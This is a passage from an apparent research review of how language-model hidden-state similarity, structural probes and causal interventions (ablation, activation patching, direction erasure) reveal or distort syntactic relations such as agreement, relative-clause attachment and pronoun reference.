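Davis and van Schijndel concluded that the final layers of GPT-2 XL and TransformerXL discard information about which noun "was" or "were" agrees with. A year later, Timkey and van Schijndel suggested that such losses may be an artefact of the similarity measure.

Their evidence comes from human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words. With raw vectors, the match between the models' scores and the ratings got worse in the final layers. After standardisation, the later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. The later layers therefore still contained information about word meaning, which a few coordinates had obscured in the raw vectors.

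This does not establish the same for agreement. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences to get one vector per word. Averaging removes information specific to one sentence, including which noun a particular "was" agrees with. They also tested neither model from the 2020 study. Their GPT-2 has a quarter of the layers of GPT-2 XL and less than half the coordinates.

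A rough calculation for the small GPT-2 shows that the suggestion is still plausible. The model's top three coordinates contribute 0.52 to the average similarity at layer 11 and 0.86 at layer 12. If these coordinates were constant, the formula above would multiply any contrast in the other coordinates by 0.48 at layer 11 and by 0.14 at layer 12. The visible contrast would then fall by about 70% from layer 11 to layer 12 with no loss of information. The top three coordinates do vary, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

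The Hugging Face software that both studies used also treats the last layer of GPT-2 differently. It normalises the last hidden state and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before returning it, but returns earlier hidden states without this step. This could cause a sudden change at layer 48 of GPT-2 XL, but not a decline that starts several layers earlier.

For TransformerXL, there may be little to explain, since the regression estimates suggest that its last layer still reflects agreement.

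Nobody seems to have re-analysed the 2020 experiments with repaired vectors, although doing so would take little compute. A researcher could run the same 192 sentences through both models, standardise each layer using separate text, and remeasure how much agreement changes the gap between the two nouns. If the effect of agreement returned in the final layers of GPT-2 XL, and removing random coordinates did not bring it back, rogue dimensions would be the likely reason it had vanished. If the effect stayed absent, that explanation would be less likely.

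### Massive activations in current models

Recent research has concentrated on a related phenomenon called massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than normal in a few coordinates of a few tokens. They appear mostly on the first token and on punctuation, and mainly in the middle layers, whereas the coordinates that Macocco and colleagues studied are extreme for most tokens and mainly in the last layer.

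*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values through models from the Llama and Qwen families. In the 36-layer version of Qwen3, layer 7 adds these values, and layers 35 and 36 cancel them by adding matching values of the opposite sign. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme values on the first token in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

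These values can distort a pronoun comparison if a candidate noun comes first. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the start of the input and found that over 98% developed massive activations in every model. In Llama 2, the affected tokens then had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another. The middle-layer vector for "Sally" in "Sally frightened Mary because she" could therefore be almost the same as the vector for any other name in that position. Fragments that begin with "The" avoid this problem, and so do inputs with a special start token, which Llama models normally add and Qwen models do not.

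Averaging the vectors of a whole text lets its first token dominate the result. This may explain some of the very high similarities between unrelated questions or sentences. If so, those similarities are a poor guide to how similar two words in mid-sentence are.

Standardisation needs care for the same reason. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000 in three coordinates of GPT-2. If one token in 128 has such a value and the rest are near zero, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 264. Dividing by it nearly erases any differences between ordinary words on that coordinate. The researcher should exclude first tokens when estimating the means and standard deviations.

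*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations arise in one layer and persist because later layers add to the same running total. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block. It is less clear why training produces massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link them to resistance to small disturbances of the input.

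Some design changes reduce these large values. In 7-billion-parameter models trained by Sun and colleagues, normalising the output of each block as well as its input lowered the largest value from 3,818 to 520. Adding a gate that lets the model scale down the output of its attention heads lowered it to about 200. Neither change made the models worse at predicting text. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that such a gate halved the largest values.

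Other changes do not help. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models a separate, protected set of coordinates for their answers, and the extreme values reappeared there. Models with the successful designs would suit a new test of pronouns because their middle layers should contain fewer extreme values, but their last layers would still need checking for coordinates that are large for most words.

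## What can similarity mistake for a syntactic relation, and what can it miss?

Even when no rogue dimension dominates the score, two hidden states can be similar for reasons other than a syntactic relation between their words. The words may be close together, share a feature such as number, or both contain information from a third word. Similarity can also miss a relation that the model encodes without making the two hidden states more alike.

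### Words that stand close together

Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a measure that detected only nearness would often seem to detect grammar. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the plain distance between hidden states on nested sentences such as "The cat that the fox chases moves". Probes trained to find syntactic links were far more accurate overall, but plain distance did as well as the probes for the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "chases". The researchers suggest this is because the two words are adjacent.

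Neighbouring tokens are likely to have similar hidden states, for two reasons. In GPT-2, each token's starting vector includes a position vector, which may be similar for neighbouring positions. Neighbouring tokens can also attend to nearly the same earlier words, so attention heads may add similar information to both.

Word distance is a serious problem for raw similarity scores. In "the chef of the aristocrats who was", the lower noun, "aristocrats", is closer to "was" than "chef" is, so the greater similarity of "was" to "aristocrats" in TransformerXL's last layer need not reflect how the model attaches the clause. The similarity contrast is less vulnerable to this problem because changing the main verb leaves both distances the same.

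### Words that share number or meaning

In the early layers of both Transformers, Davis and van Schijndel found "was" and "were" to be more similar to the noun they agreed with. They treated this as syntactic knowledge that later layers lose. But "was" and "chef" are both singular whatever their relation in the sentence, so the similarity may reflect only shared number. If the model marks number the same way on nouns and verbs, the effect would appear even in a list of unconnected words. Early layers have combined little context, which makes this explanation more plausible.

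Each of these sentences begins with "the man" or "the woman", which can serve as a control because it is always singular and the relative clause does not describe it. If "was" is more similar to "woman" than "were" is, by about as much as for a singular "chef", shared number is enough to explain the result.

Shared grammatical number can cause errors in trained probes too. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", in which another noun separates the subject from the verb. Their probe found the subject less often when both nouns had the same number.

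Shared meaning is harder to exclude. In "The king pardoned the man because he", the hidden state of "he" may resemble that of "king" merely because it contains information from "pardoned", and pardoning is something kings do. Swapping the nouns controls for this, because in "The man pardoned the king because he" the association favours the object. Comparing the original with a sentence that has a different verb doesn't, because the association depends on the combination of verb and noun.

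Another approach is to replace the content words with invented ones, which removes the meaning but keeps the grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested trained probes on such "Jabberwocky" sentences, and Diego-Simón and colleagues note that the probes' performance did not generalize to them. A drawback of this approach is that tokenizers usually split invented words into several pieces.

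### A common source

Two words can also grow alike because both have absorbed the same third word. Let n be a noun's vector, p the vector of a later pronoun or "who", and v the verb's vector. Suppose that attention heads copy the verb faithfully, adding αv to the noun and βv to the later word. The dot product becomes

(n + αv)·(p + βv) = n·p + β(n·v) + α(p·v) + αβ|v|²

The last term is positive whenever both words take in some of the verb's vector. For example, if n = (1, 0, 0), p = (0, 1, 0), v = (0, 0, 1) and α = β = ½, the cosine similarity of the noun and the later word rises from 0 to 0.2, although neither has taken in anything from the other.

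Word order limits where this can happen. In a one-directional model, a noun that comes before the verb cannot absorb it, so α is zero and the last term disappears. This is true of "mother" in "The mother amused the girl because she". But "girl" follows the verb, so "girl" and "she" may become more similar because both absorbed "amused". In "admired the agent of the rockers who", both nouns follow the verb, so both can absorb it.

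A common source would produce the 2020 effects only if the verb influenced hidden states more strongly in some conditions than in others. This is plausible for the relative clauses. The higher noun is the main verb's object and is closer to it than the lower noun is, so its hidden state may carry more information about the verb. Some of the neutral verbs also come with a preposition, as in "works with the agent", and the noun's hidden state may then carry information about "with" in place of some information about the verb. An object-biased verb would then make "who" more similar to the higher noun and barely change its similarity to the lower noun, which is the pattern Davis and van Schijndel report.

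| Effect reported in 2020 | Does the noun follow the verb? | Could a common source explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: "she" and the subject | No | Not directly |
| TransformerXL: "she" and the object | Yes | Yes |
| Both models: "who" and the higher noun | Yes | Yes |
| TransformerXL: "was" or "were" and the higher noun | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 XL: "was" or "were" and the higher noun, only if they agree | Yes | Only in part |

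TransformerXL's result for pronouns fits this account well, because similarity changed for the object but not the subject, and only the object's hidden state can contain information about the verb. GPT-2 XL's result for "was" and "were" fits less well, because a shared trace of the main verb doesn't obviously explain why the effect would depend on agreement.

The effect for GPT-2 XL's pronouns is the hardest to explain away, but it has a possible indirect explanation. The verb can attend to its subject, so v may contain part of the vector for "mother", which would make n·v positive. If "she" then takes more from "amused" than from "applauded", it becomes more similar to "mother". The similarity would then reflect the verb's link to its subject rather than the pronoun's link to its antecedent.

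Several controls would help distinguish these accounts. For relative clauses, the easiest is to compare "who" with a fixed vector for "agent", taken from a text in which no verb precedes the noun. That vector contains no information about "admired", so if the similarity is still higher after "admired" than after "works with", the difference must come from the vector for "who". Another control is to replace "who" with a word that describes neither noun, as in "The man admired the agent of the rockers yesterday". If "yesterday" becomes just as similar to "agent" as "who" does, the effect is not due to attachment.

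Another useful test would keep the verb but reduce the need for an explanation. People seem to attach the clause to the higher noun after "scolded" because they expect it to give a reason. A sentence that begins "Because the soup was cold, the woman scolded the chef of the aristocrats who" already gives one. The preference for the higher noun should therefore weaken, while the effect of the word "scolded" itself on the hidden states should stay much the same.

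Putting the pronoun sentences in the passive reverses the order of the nouns. In "The girl was applauded by the mother because she", a common source could make "she" more similar to "mother" but not to "girl". If readers still take "she" to be the girl, an effect of reference would instead make "she" more similar to "girl". Researchers would need new ratings from readers, since the passive may change which noun they take "she" to mean.

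One could test the indirect route through the verb by replacing "she" with "it", which cannot refer to either woman. "Because" would be a poor choice for this test, since GPT-2 XL predicts the pronoun from the hidden state of "because", which may therefore already reflect the expected referent.

A common source can make two vectors much more similar, as a study of whole sentences shows. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) subtracted the vector for a sentence's Spanish translation from the vectors for the English sentence and an English paraphrase, which made the pair much more similar. In early layers, the translation's vector had almost nothing in common with either English vector, so the subtraction mainly gave both the same new component. In the formula above, α and β are both −1 here, so the last term is |v|².

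### Simple features can hide complex ones

A similarity score can also stay low when the model has learned a relation well. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned an easy and a hard feature equally well, but its hidden states mostly reflected the easy one. Even the units that responded to the hard feature varied mostly with the easy one.

There are two main proposed causes for why simple features take up more of the variance than complex ones. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the complex feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a complex feature can take several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. An example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions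 holds.

The antecedent in the implicit-causality sentences has this structure, because neither the type of verb nor the position of the noun determines it alone. "She" refers to the mother if "mother" is the subject of a subject-biased verb or the object of an object-biased verb. Number and gender are much simpler, because a model can identify them from single words. The antecedent should therefore account for only a small part of the pronoun's hidden state, even in a model that resolves pronouns well.

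Changing the similarity score may not help, since Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases with cosine similarity, and in both Transformers and simpler networks. However, their main examples are small networks trained to output both features. GPT-2 XL was trained only to predict the next word, so a faint trace of the antecedent may also mean it learned the distinction poorly.

In principle, the similarity of hidden states could reveal nothing about what a model computes. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system that used it could resolve every pronoun correctly while its internal states were unreadable by design. Lampinen and colleagues use this example only to show what is possible. Such calculation is generally too slow for practical use, which might partly explain why trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

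### Relations held as positions or pointers

A pronoun's hidden state can identify its antecedent without containing a copy of the noun. It might contain only the information "first noun", which a later attention head uses to retrieve the noun itself. Suppose the nouns' vectors use only the first two of four coordinates, while the pronoun's vector is (0, 0, 1, 0) for "first noun" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "second noun". The pronoun's dot product with each noun is then zero, even though its vector specifies which noun is the antecedent.

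Language models do something like this when they answer questions about who goes with what. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their texts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. They ran the model on this text but replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a different text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann.

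The answer depends on what the transplanted state contains:

- If it contains a position (second), the model should answer "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question (Ann), the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original text.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer (pie), the model should answer "pie".

All three mechanisms occurred. In longer texts with 20 groups of three linked words, position almost fully determined the answers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for the rest, and which of them mattered more depended on whether the answer came first, second or third in its group. A simple formula that combined all three matched the model's probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

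The models need a pointer because no token can attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the hidden state of "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", so the model cannot find the name by searching for a hidden state that combines the two. It must first attend from the question to the earlier "tea" and retrieve a pointer to the name that belongs with it.

In a further experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the pointer from the word it points to by transplanting a state from a text in which Ann loved cod into a text that did not contain the word "cod". Transplanting the state at the last layer before the model fetches its answer did not make the model answer "cod", but transplanting it one layer later did. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer with no target in the second text, and the later state contained the word itself.

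In a layer-by-layer comparison, a score based on the word's own vector could miss the pointer and rise only after the model has retrieved the word, which would place the relation in too late a layer. Some pointers would still raise similarity, if the noun carries a matching label in the same coordinates. But attention compares words through separate query and key matrices, so the labels need not be similar. The experiments used questions about lists and do not establish that models resolve "she" in this way.

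### The structural probe as a fitted measure of similarity

Instead of using a ready-made score, researchers can fit one to known grammatical relations. Hewitt and Manning introduced the best-known method, the structural probe, in 2019. It looks for a matrix B such that, for every two words i and j in a sentence with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ,

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the parse tree

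In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" is one step from "moves" in the syntax tree and "cat" is two, although "cat" is right next to the verb in the sentence. After fitting B on sentences with known trees, the researcher applies it to new sentences and joins the words of each into the tree with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links in that tree.

The fitted matrix can remove rogue dimensions and enlarge small differences that matter for syntax. It can also reveal some copies that cosine misses. Suppose that "doctor" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "nurse" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and a pronoun holds a copy of "doctor" in the other two coordinates, as (0, 0, 1, 0). The squared distance from the pronoun to each noun is 2. A matrix that adds the third coordinate to the first and the fourth to the second turns these vectors into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the pronoun matches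 "doctor". But if a head instead rotates each noun by 90 degrees within the same two coordinates, the only matrix that maps every noun and its copy to the same point is one that erases both coordinates.

Standard probes learn from parse trees, which show where a relative clause attaches but do not link pronouns to their antecedents. To study "she", a researcher would have to fit the probe's matrix to antecedents instead.

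A fitted probe may learn something that the model does not represent in any useful way. A probe with 64 rows for hidden states of 768 numbers has 49,152 adjustable values. Researchers usually keep probes small so that the probes do not "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* explains.

A probe can also learn a shortcut from its training sentences. Most grammatical links in ordinary text join adjacent words, so a probe that tends to link neighbours will often be right. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes for Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and BERT-large on 80,000 constructed sentences. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy fell by 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. With one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered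 correct ones. The predictability of the words made little difference.

As a control, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fitted the same kind of probe to a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe recovered 9.3% of the links, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. The high score therefore depends on something BERT learned from ordered text, not on the probe alone. That could still be partly how close words are to each other, since training on shuffled words does little to teach a model which words stand together.

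### Which relations do probes recover, and at which layers?

Vigneaux and colleagues fitted probes at many points in five models, using sentences from the Wall Street Journal. These are the points at which each model's probe did best:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 8 | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 12 | 9 | 78.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 22 | 15 | 76.2% |
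| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 12 | 8 | 77.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 8 | 78.3% |

The last layer was not the best in any of them. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found the same general pattern with 13 probes on a different collection of sentences. Their scores rose from the starting vectors to a plateau in the middle layers, then fell moderately towards the output. The peak scores were between 56% and 67% of links.

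The overall score doesn't show the order in which different relations appear. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that, for simple one-clause sentences in BERT, links within phrases such as the subject or object appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents, including its subject and object. A subject-verb relation may therefore be absent at a layer where the model already represents the phrases well.

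This study found no decline in the last layers, probably because it used a weighted average of the hidden states from each layer and all earlier ones, which kept information from the earlier layers available. Whether a distinction seems to fade therefore depends partly on whether the researcher examines a layer alone or together with those below it. The averages do not show whether the last layer by itself still contains the distinction.

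Recovery also varies widely between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes did best on set phrases such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies" and on the auxiliary verbs of passives. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The probes recovered objects better than subjects, and their results for the link between a noun and the verb of its relative clause were in the lower-middle range.

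Distance explains much of this variation. In most relations, recovery falls steeply over the first few words and then levels off, roughly in line with the logarithm of the distance. For BERT, the researchers' regression implies that doubling all the distances in a relation lowers its recovery by about 17 percentage points. Probes also recover a relation less well if its heads differ more in meaning, which suggests that what they detect depends partly on the particular words and not only on an abstract relation.

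The effect of distance has exceptions. Probes recovered object clauses, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", about equally well at all distances. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that deeper layers were more likely to recover long-distance links.

These findings are a reason for caution about the relative clauses from 2020. In "the chef of the aristocrats who was", the higher noun, "chef", is five words from the verb, and the lower noun, "aristocrats", is two. A probe trained on ordinary text may favour "aristocrats" just because it is nearer, regardless of how the model handles the clause. Training the probe on sentences where the nearer noun is correct only half the time would remove this advantage.

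### Removing an average "syntax" vector

Another way to find out what a similarity score reflects is to remove a suspected component and see how far the score falls. Acevedo and colleagues did this for whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

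For each sentence x, they averaged the hidden states of other sentences with the same sequence to get a vector s. The average should keep what the sentences share and cancel most of what they do not. They then removed the part of x that points in the direction of s:

x − (x·s / |s|²)s

This operation avoids the artefact of the Spanish translation. If x has nothing in common with s, then x·s is zero and nothing changes.

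The similarity score is high when sentences that are close together in one set have partners that are close together in the other. It was zero for random pairs. With each sentence represented by its last six hidden states joined end to end, matched pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the hidden states instead lowered the scores, presumably because it discards word order, but they stayed above 0.4.

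Removing the syntax vector lowered the similarity considerably at all depths. As a control, the researchers removed the vector for a different, randomly chosen sequence of parts of speech. This had a smaller effect in the early and late layers, as expected if the correct vector contains specific information about the sentence's syntax. But in the middle layers, removing the control vector also had a strong effect when the hidden states were joined end to end. The researchers don't explain this. The average vectors for different sequences may point in partly the same direction, so removing one also removes part of the others.

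A classifier gave a clearer result. It identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech from the intact hidden states 85% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed a wrong syntax vector and to 10% when they removed the right one. It stayed at 85% when they removed an average vector for the sentence's meaning, which they made from translations into six languages.

Paraphrases were least similar in the early layers and most similar in the middle layers, while the similarity of sentences with matching syntax changed little across layers. Removing the meaning vector affected syntactic similarity little more than removing a wrong meaning vector did. But removing the syntax vector reduced the similarity of paraphrases, so meaning and syntax are only partly separated.

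The study defines syntax as a sequence of parts of speech, which describes it only coarsely. Its labelling scheme gives "was" and "were" the same past-tense label, so "the chef of the aristocrats who was" and "the chef of the aristocrats who were" have the same sequence despite their different attachments, and the study's syntax vector cannot separate them. A researcher could average the hidden states of "was" and "were" over many sentences with high attachment, do the same for low attachment, and remove the difference between the two averages. Number would have to be balanced within each group, or the difference might reflect number as well as attachment. If removing this difference reduced the effect of attachment on similarity much more than removing a mismatched vector did, the similarity score would depend on something specific to attachment.

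## Does the model use what the similarity reveals?

Suppose that "she" really is more similar to "mother" after "amused" than after "applauded". To conclude that the model uses this difference to interpret the pronoun, a researcher has to establish five things:

1. The contrast is reliable, so it would recur with other verbs and nouns.
2. It comes from content that the two hidden states share, and not from an artefact such as a rogue dimension.
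3. That content is the relation in question (here, that "she" refers to the mother), and not number, nearness or a common source.
4. Later layers read that content.
5. Reading it changes the model's output.

Similarity scores can establish the first step. With controls such as standardised vectors, swapped nouns and passive sentences, they can also support the second and third, but they cannot establish the last two. The scores at layer 20 depend only on the first 20 layers, so replacing all the later layers with ones that ignore the antecedent would not change those scores.

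Testing steps 4 and 5 requires causal intervention. If altering a hidden state changes the output in the predicted direction, the result supports both steps, but if only later hidden states change, it supports step 4 alone.

The model may use the relation even if step 1 fails, since later layers may use a rotated copy of the noun's hidden state.

### Do models that encode syntax better have better grammar?

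Comparing many models is easier than intervening on one. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how well each model encodes syntax, they used three probes, including the structural probe, which fits distances between hidden states to a parse tree. They measured grammatical accuracy with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly different unacceptable one, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

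None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe came closest, with a p-value of 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data do not rule out a moderate relation. The models are also not fully independent because they include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

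The researchers then tested 13 areas of grammar separately and found significant correlations only for anaphor agreement, which concerns whether a word like "himself" matches its antecedent. They distrust this result because a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning and ignore syntax, also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular word forms. But the control probe does not explain the result for anaphor agreement, because adding it to the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope (from 0.165 to 0.168).

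Agarwal and colleagues ran a more direct test on individual links, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They compared whether the probe found the critical link with whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of four difficult sets, the two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. They conclude that finding the link does not predict whether the model will choose correctly.

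That match rate is hard to interpret without the success rates of the probe and the model. Suppose the probe finds the link in 50% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 90% of pairs. If the two are unrelated, they match 50% of the time. If the model is right every time the probe finds the link, they still match only 60% of the time, because both succeed in 50% of cases and both fail in 10%. A correlation within each model would better distinguish these two cases.

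The researchers also compared the probe's whole-sentence scores on pairs that a model got right with its scores on pairs that the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher scores for the correct pairs in at least five models. This is a weak test of whether models use the information the probe finds, because most links in a sentence are irrelevant to the choice.

A null result across models shows that probe scores are a poor guide to which model has better grammar, but not that any one model fails to use what the probe finds. Suppose every model relies entirely on its encoding of the subject to produce a verb form, and encodes it well enough to produce the correct one. Probe scores may still differ, because some models store the information in a form that a linear probe recovers more easily. The correlation would then be zero, although erasing that encoding would ruin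 every model's performance. Conversely, if larger models do better on both measures, the two will correlate even if no model uses what the probe detects. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their results leave steps 4 and 5 open.

### Erasing and reversing a direction

One way to intervene is to change a hidden state along a single direction. Let b be a vector of length 1, and let λ = h·b be the size of the hidden state h in that direction. The researcher replaces h with

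h − αλb

Setting α to 1 removes the component along b, and setting it to 2 reverses the component's direction but keeps its size. So if b separates singular from plural subjects, α = 1 should erase the subject's number and α = 2 should reverse it.

Reversing grammatical number gives more convincing evidence than erasing it. When a model has to choose between "is" and "are", erasing number should lower its accuracy to about 50%, but so might any serious damage. Reversing it should lower accuracy to nearly 0%, because the model should consistently choose the wrong form.

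Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this in BERT, using sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the main verb hidden. To find directions that encode subject number, they trained a classifier to tell singular from plural subjects, removed the direction it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained, repeating this to get up to eight directions.

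BERT originally chose the right verb form 91.7% of the time. Pushing the hidden states of all the words at layer 8 towards the opposite grammatical number made BERT choose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. When only the subject's hidden state at that layer was changed, BERT still chose the right form 57.5% of the time.

The effect of changing the subject's hidden state depended on whether another word also revealed the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" does. Changing its hidden state alone, at any layer up to 6, lowered accuracy almost to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" is singular too. Changing the hidden state of "author" then had no effect, and neither did changing those of "author" and "admires" together, because the information had spread to other words. A researcher who compared only the subject and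 the main verb would miss the other words that carry this information.

At layers 10 to 12, the interventions at first had no effect. Hao and Linzen then looked for directions in the hidden state at the masked verb's position rather than the subject's, and accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. The first interventions had therefore failed because they used the wrong directions. Hao and Linzen point out that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding, since the search may have missed it.

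The changes were also specific to number. Applying them to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas changes in eight random directions made it far worse. The main results were similar in 25 other copies of BERT trained from different starting points.

This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. It does not show that BERT uses the similarity between a subject and its verb, although shared number could contribute to that similarity.

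### Switching off coordinates and neurons

Researchers can also erase individual coordinates. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL. For each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they set to zero the 1% of coordinates whose size differed most between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, then tested the model on new pairs from the same set.

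Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model, so the evidence that models use what the similarity reveals is good for some models and almost absent for others.

Different kinds of agreement relied partly on the same coordinates. The coordinates for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement, and agreement between a word like "himself" and its antecedent overlapped by 15% to 23% with one another, but by only 6% to 8% with those for other areas of grammar. If a pronoun and a noun are similar on these coordinates, the reason may be agreement in general rather than that they refer to the same thing.

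The most relevant experiment on implicit causality is by Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*. They used GPT-2 XL, the model in which Davis and van Schijndel reported the similarity contrast for subjects. They gave it fragments like "Gary scared Anna because" and compared its scores for "he" and "she". The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the expected pronoun.

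Using half of the fragments, they estimated how much each neuron favoured the expected pronoun. They then switched off the strongest neurons, or doubled their activity, and tested the model on the other half:

| | Average score difference | Corresponding odds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Top 5 neurons off | 0.24 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Top 50 neurons off | 0.04 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 50 random neurons off | 0.57 | 1.8 to 1 |
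| Top 5 neurons doubled | 1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Top 50 neurons doubled | 3.47 | 32 to 1 |

These few neurons clearly affect the model's choice of pronoun, but they may not be specific to implicit causality. Duan and colleagues selected neurons that push the output towards the expected pronoun. That method would also select a neuron that becomes active whenever a male referent is likely, for whatever reason. One could check this by switching off the same neurons and testing fragments like "The king said that", where implicit causality plays no part. If the preference for "he" vanished there too, the neurons would be part of a general mechanism for choosing pronouns.

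The experiment also does not show whether GPT-2 XL uses the hidden state of "she", since the prediction comes from the hidden state of "because".

### Swapping activations between sentences

Instead of erasing information from a hidden state, a researcher can replace it with information from another sentence. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect and saves the hidden states from the second, then runs the first sentence again with one of the saved states inserted at the same layer and word. If the prediction moves towards the one for the second sentence, later layers must use something in the inserted state.

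An early study of pronouns, *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* by Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), intervened at every layer. The sentences came in pairs like "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The last word determines whether "he" refers to Paul or George. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave the two names in its place.

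The experiments concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. The model was right about both sentences in only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, and the main analysis covers 58 pairs that it handled correctly. Swapping the hidden state of "successful" for that of "available" in early layers switched the predicted name. This effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the pronoun's position had a significant effect from layer 6, and those at the two names from layer 9. Swapping synonyms such as "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect.

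The antecedent therefore affected the hidden states of the names as well as the pronoun's, as is possible in a two-sided model.

The positions where swaps had the largest effect at a given layer also depended on the clue. In another version, the verb's number identified the antecedent, as in "They tried to call George but" followed by "weren't" or "wasn't". In that version, swaps at the pronoun's position had the largest effect from about layer 7. With "successful" and "available", swaps at the names still had a larger effect than swaps at the pronoun's position as late as layer 11. A layer that shows the relation clearly in one kind of sentence may therefore be the wrong one to examine in another.

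Dang, Nouwen and Poesio studied plural pronouns using pairs of fragments such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and the same text with "bike" instead of "sister". The "sister" version makes "them" a likely next word, while the "bike" version favours "her". The researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in the "sister" version with those from the "bike" version and measured the change in the probability of "them".

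An ordinary swap can affect the output through any later part of the model. To isolate direct effects, the researchers also used path patching, which holds the other components at their original values. In Qwen3-1.7B, only the attention heads in layer 23 directly affected the probability of "them", and two of these heads affected it most.

An earlier attention head, at layer 13, is more relevant to similarity. Pronouns attend to their antecedents in this head, which accounted for around 25% of the difference in probability. This suggests that links between earlier pronouns and their antecedents help determine a later pronoun, although the experiment does not test how the model interprets "he". The researchers infer the head's role from where it attends, which does not show what it copies. They are also unsure whether the whole mechanism is specific to reference.

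### Searching for a causal subspace

Swapping a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, including information that has nothing to do with the antecedent. Distributed alignment search tries to find the part that carries a particular relation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the general formula. If R is a rotation, it becomes

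new state = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh₁ + DRh₂]

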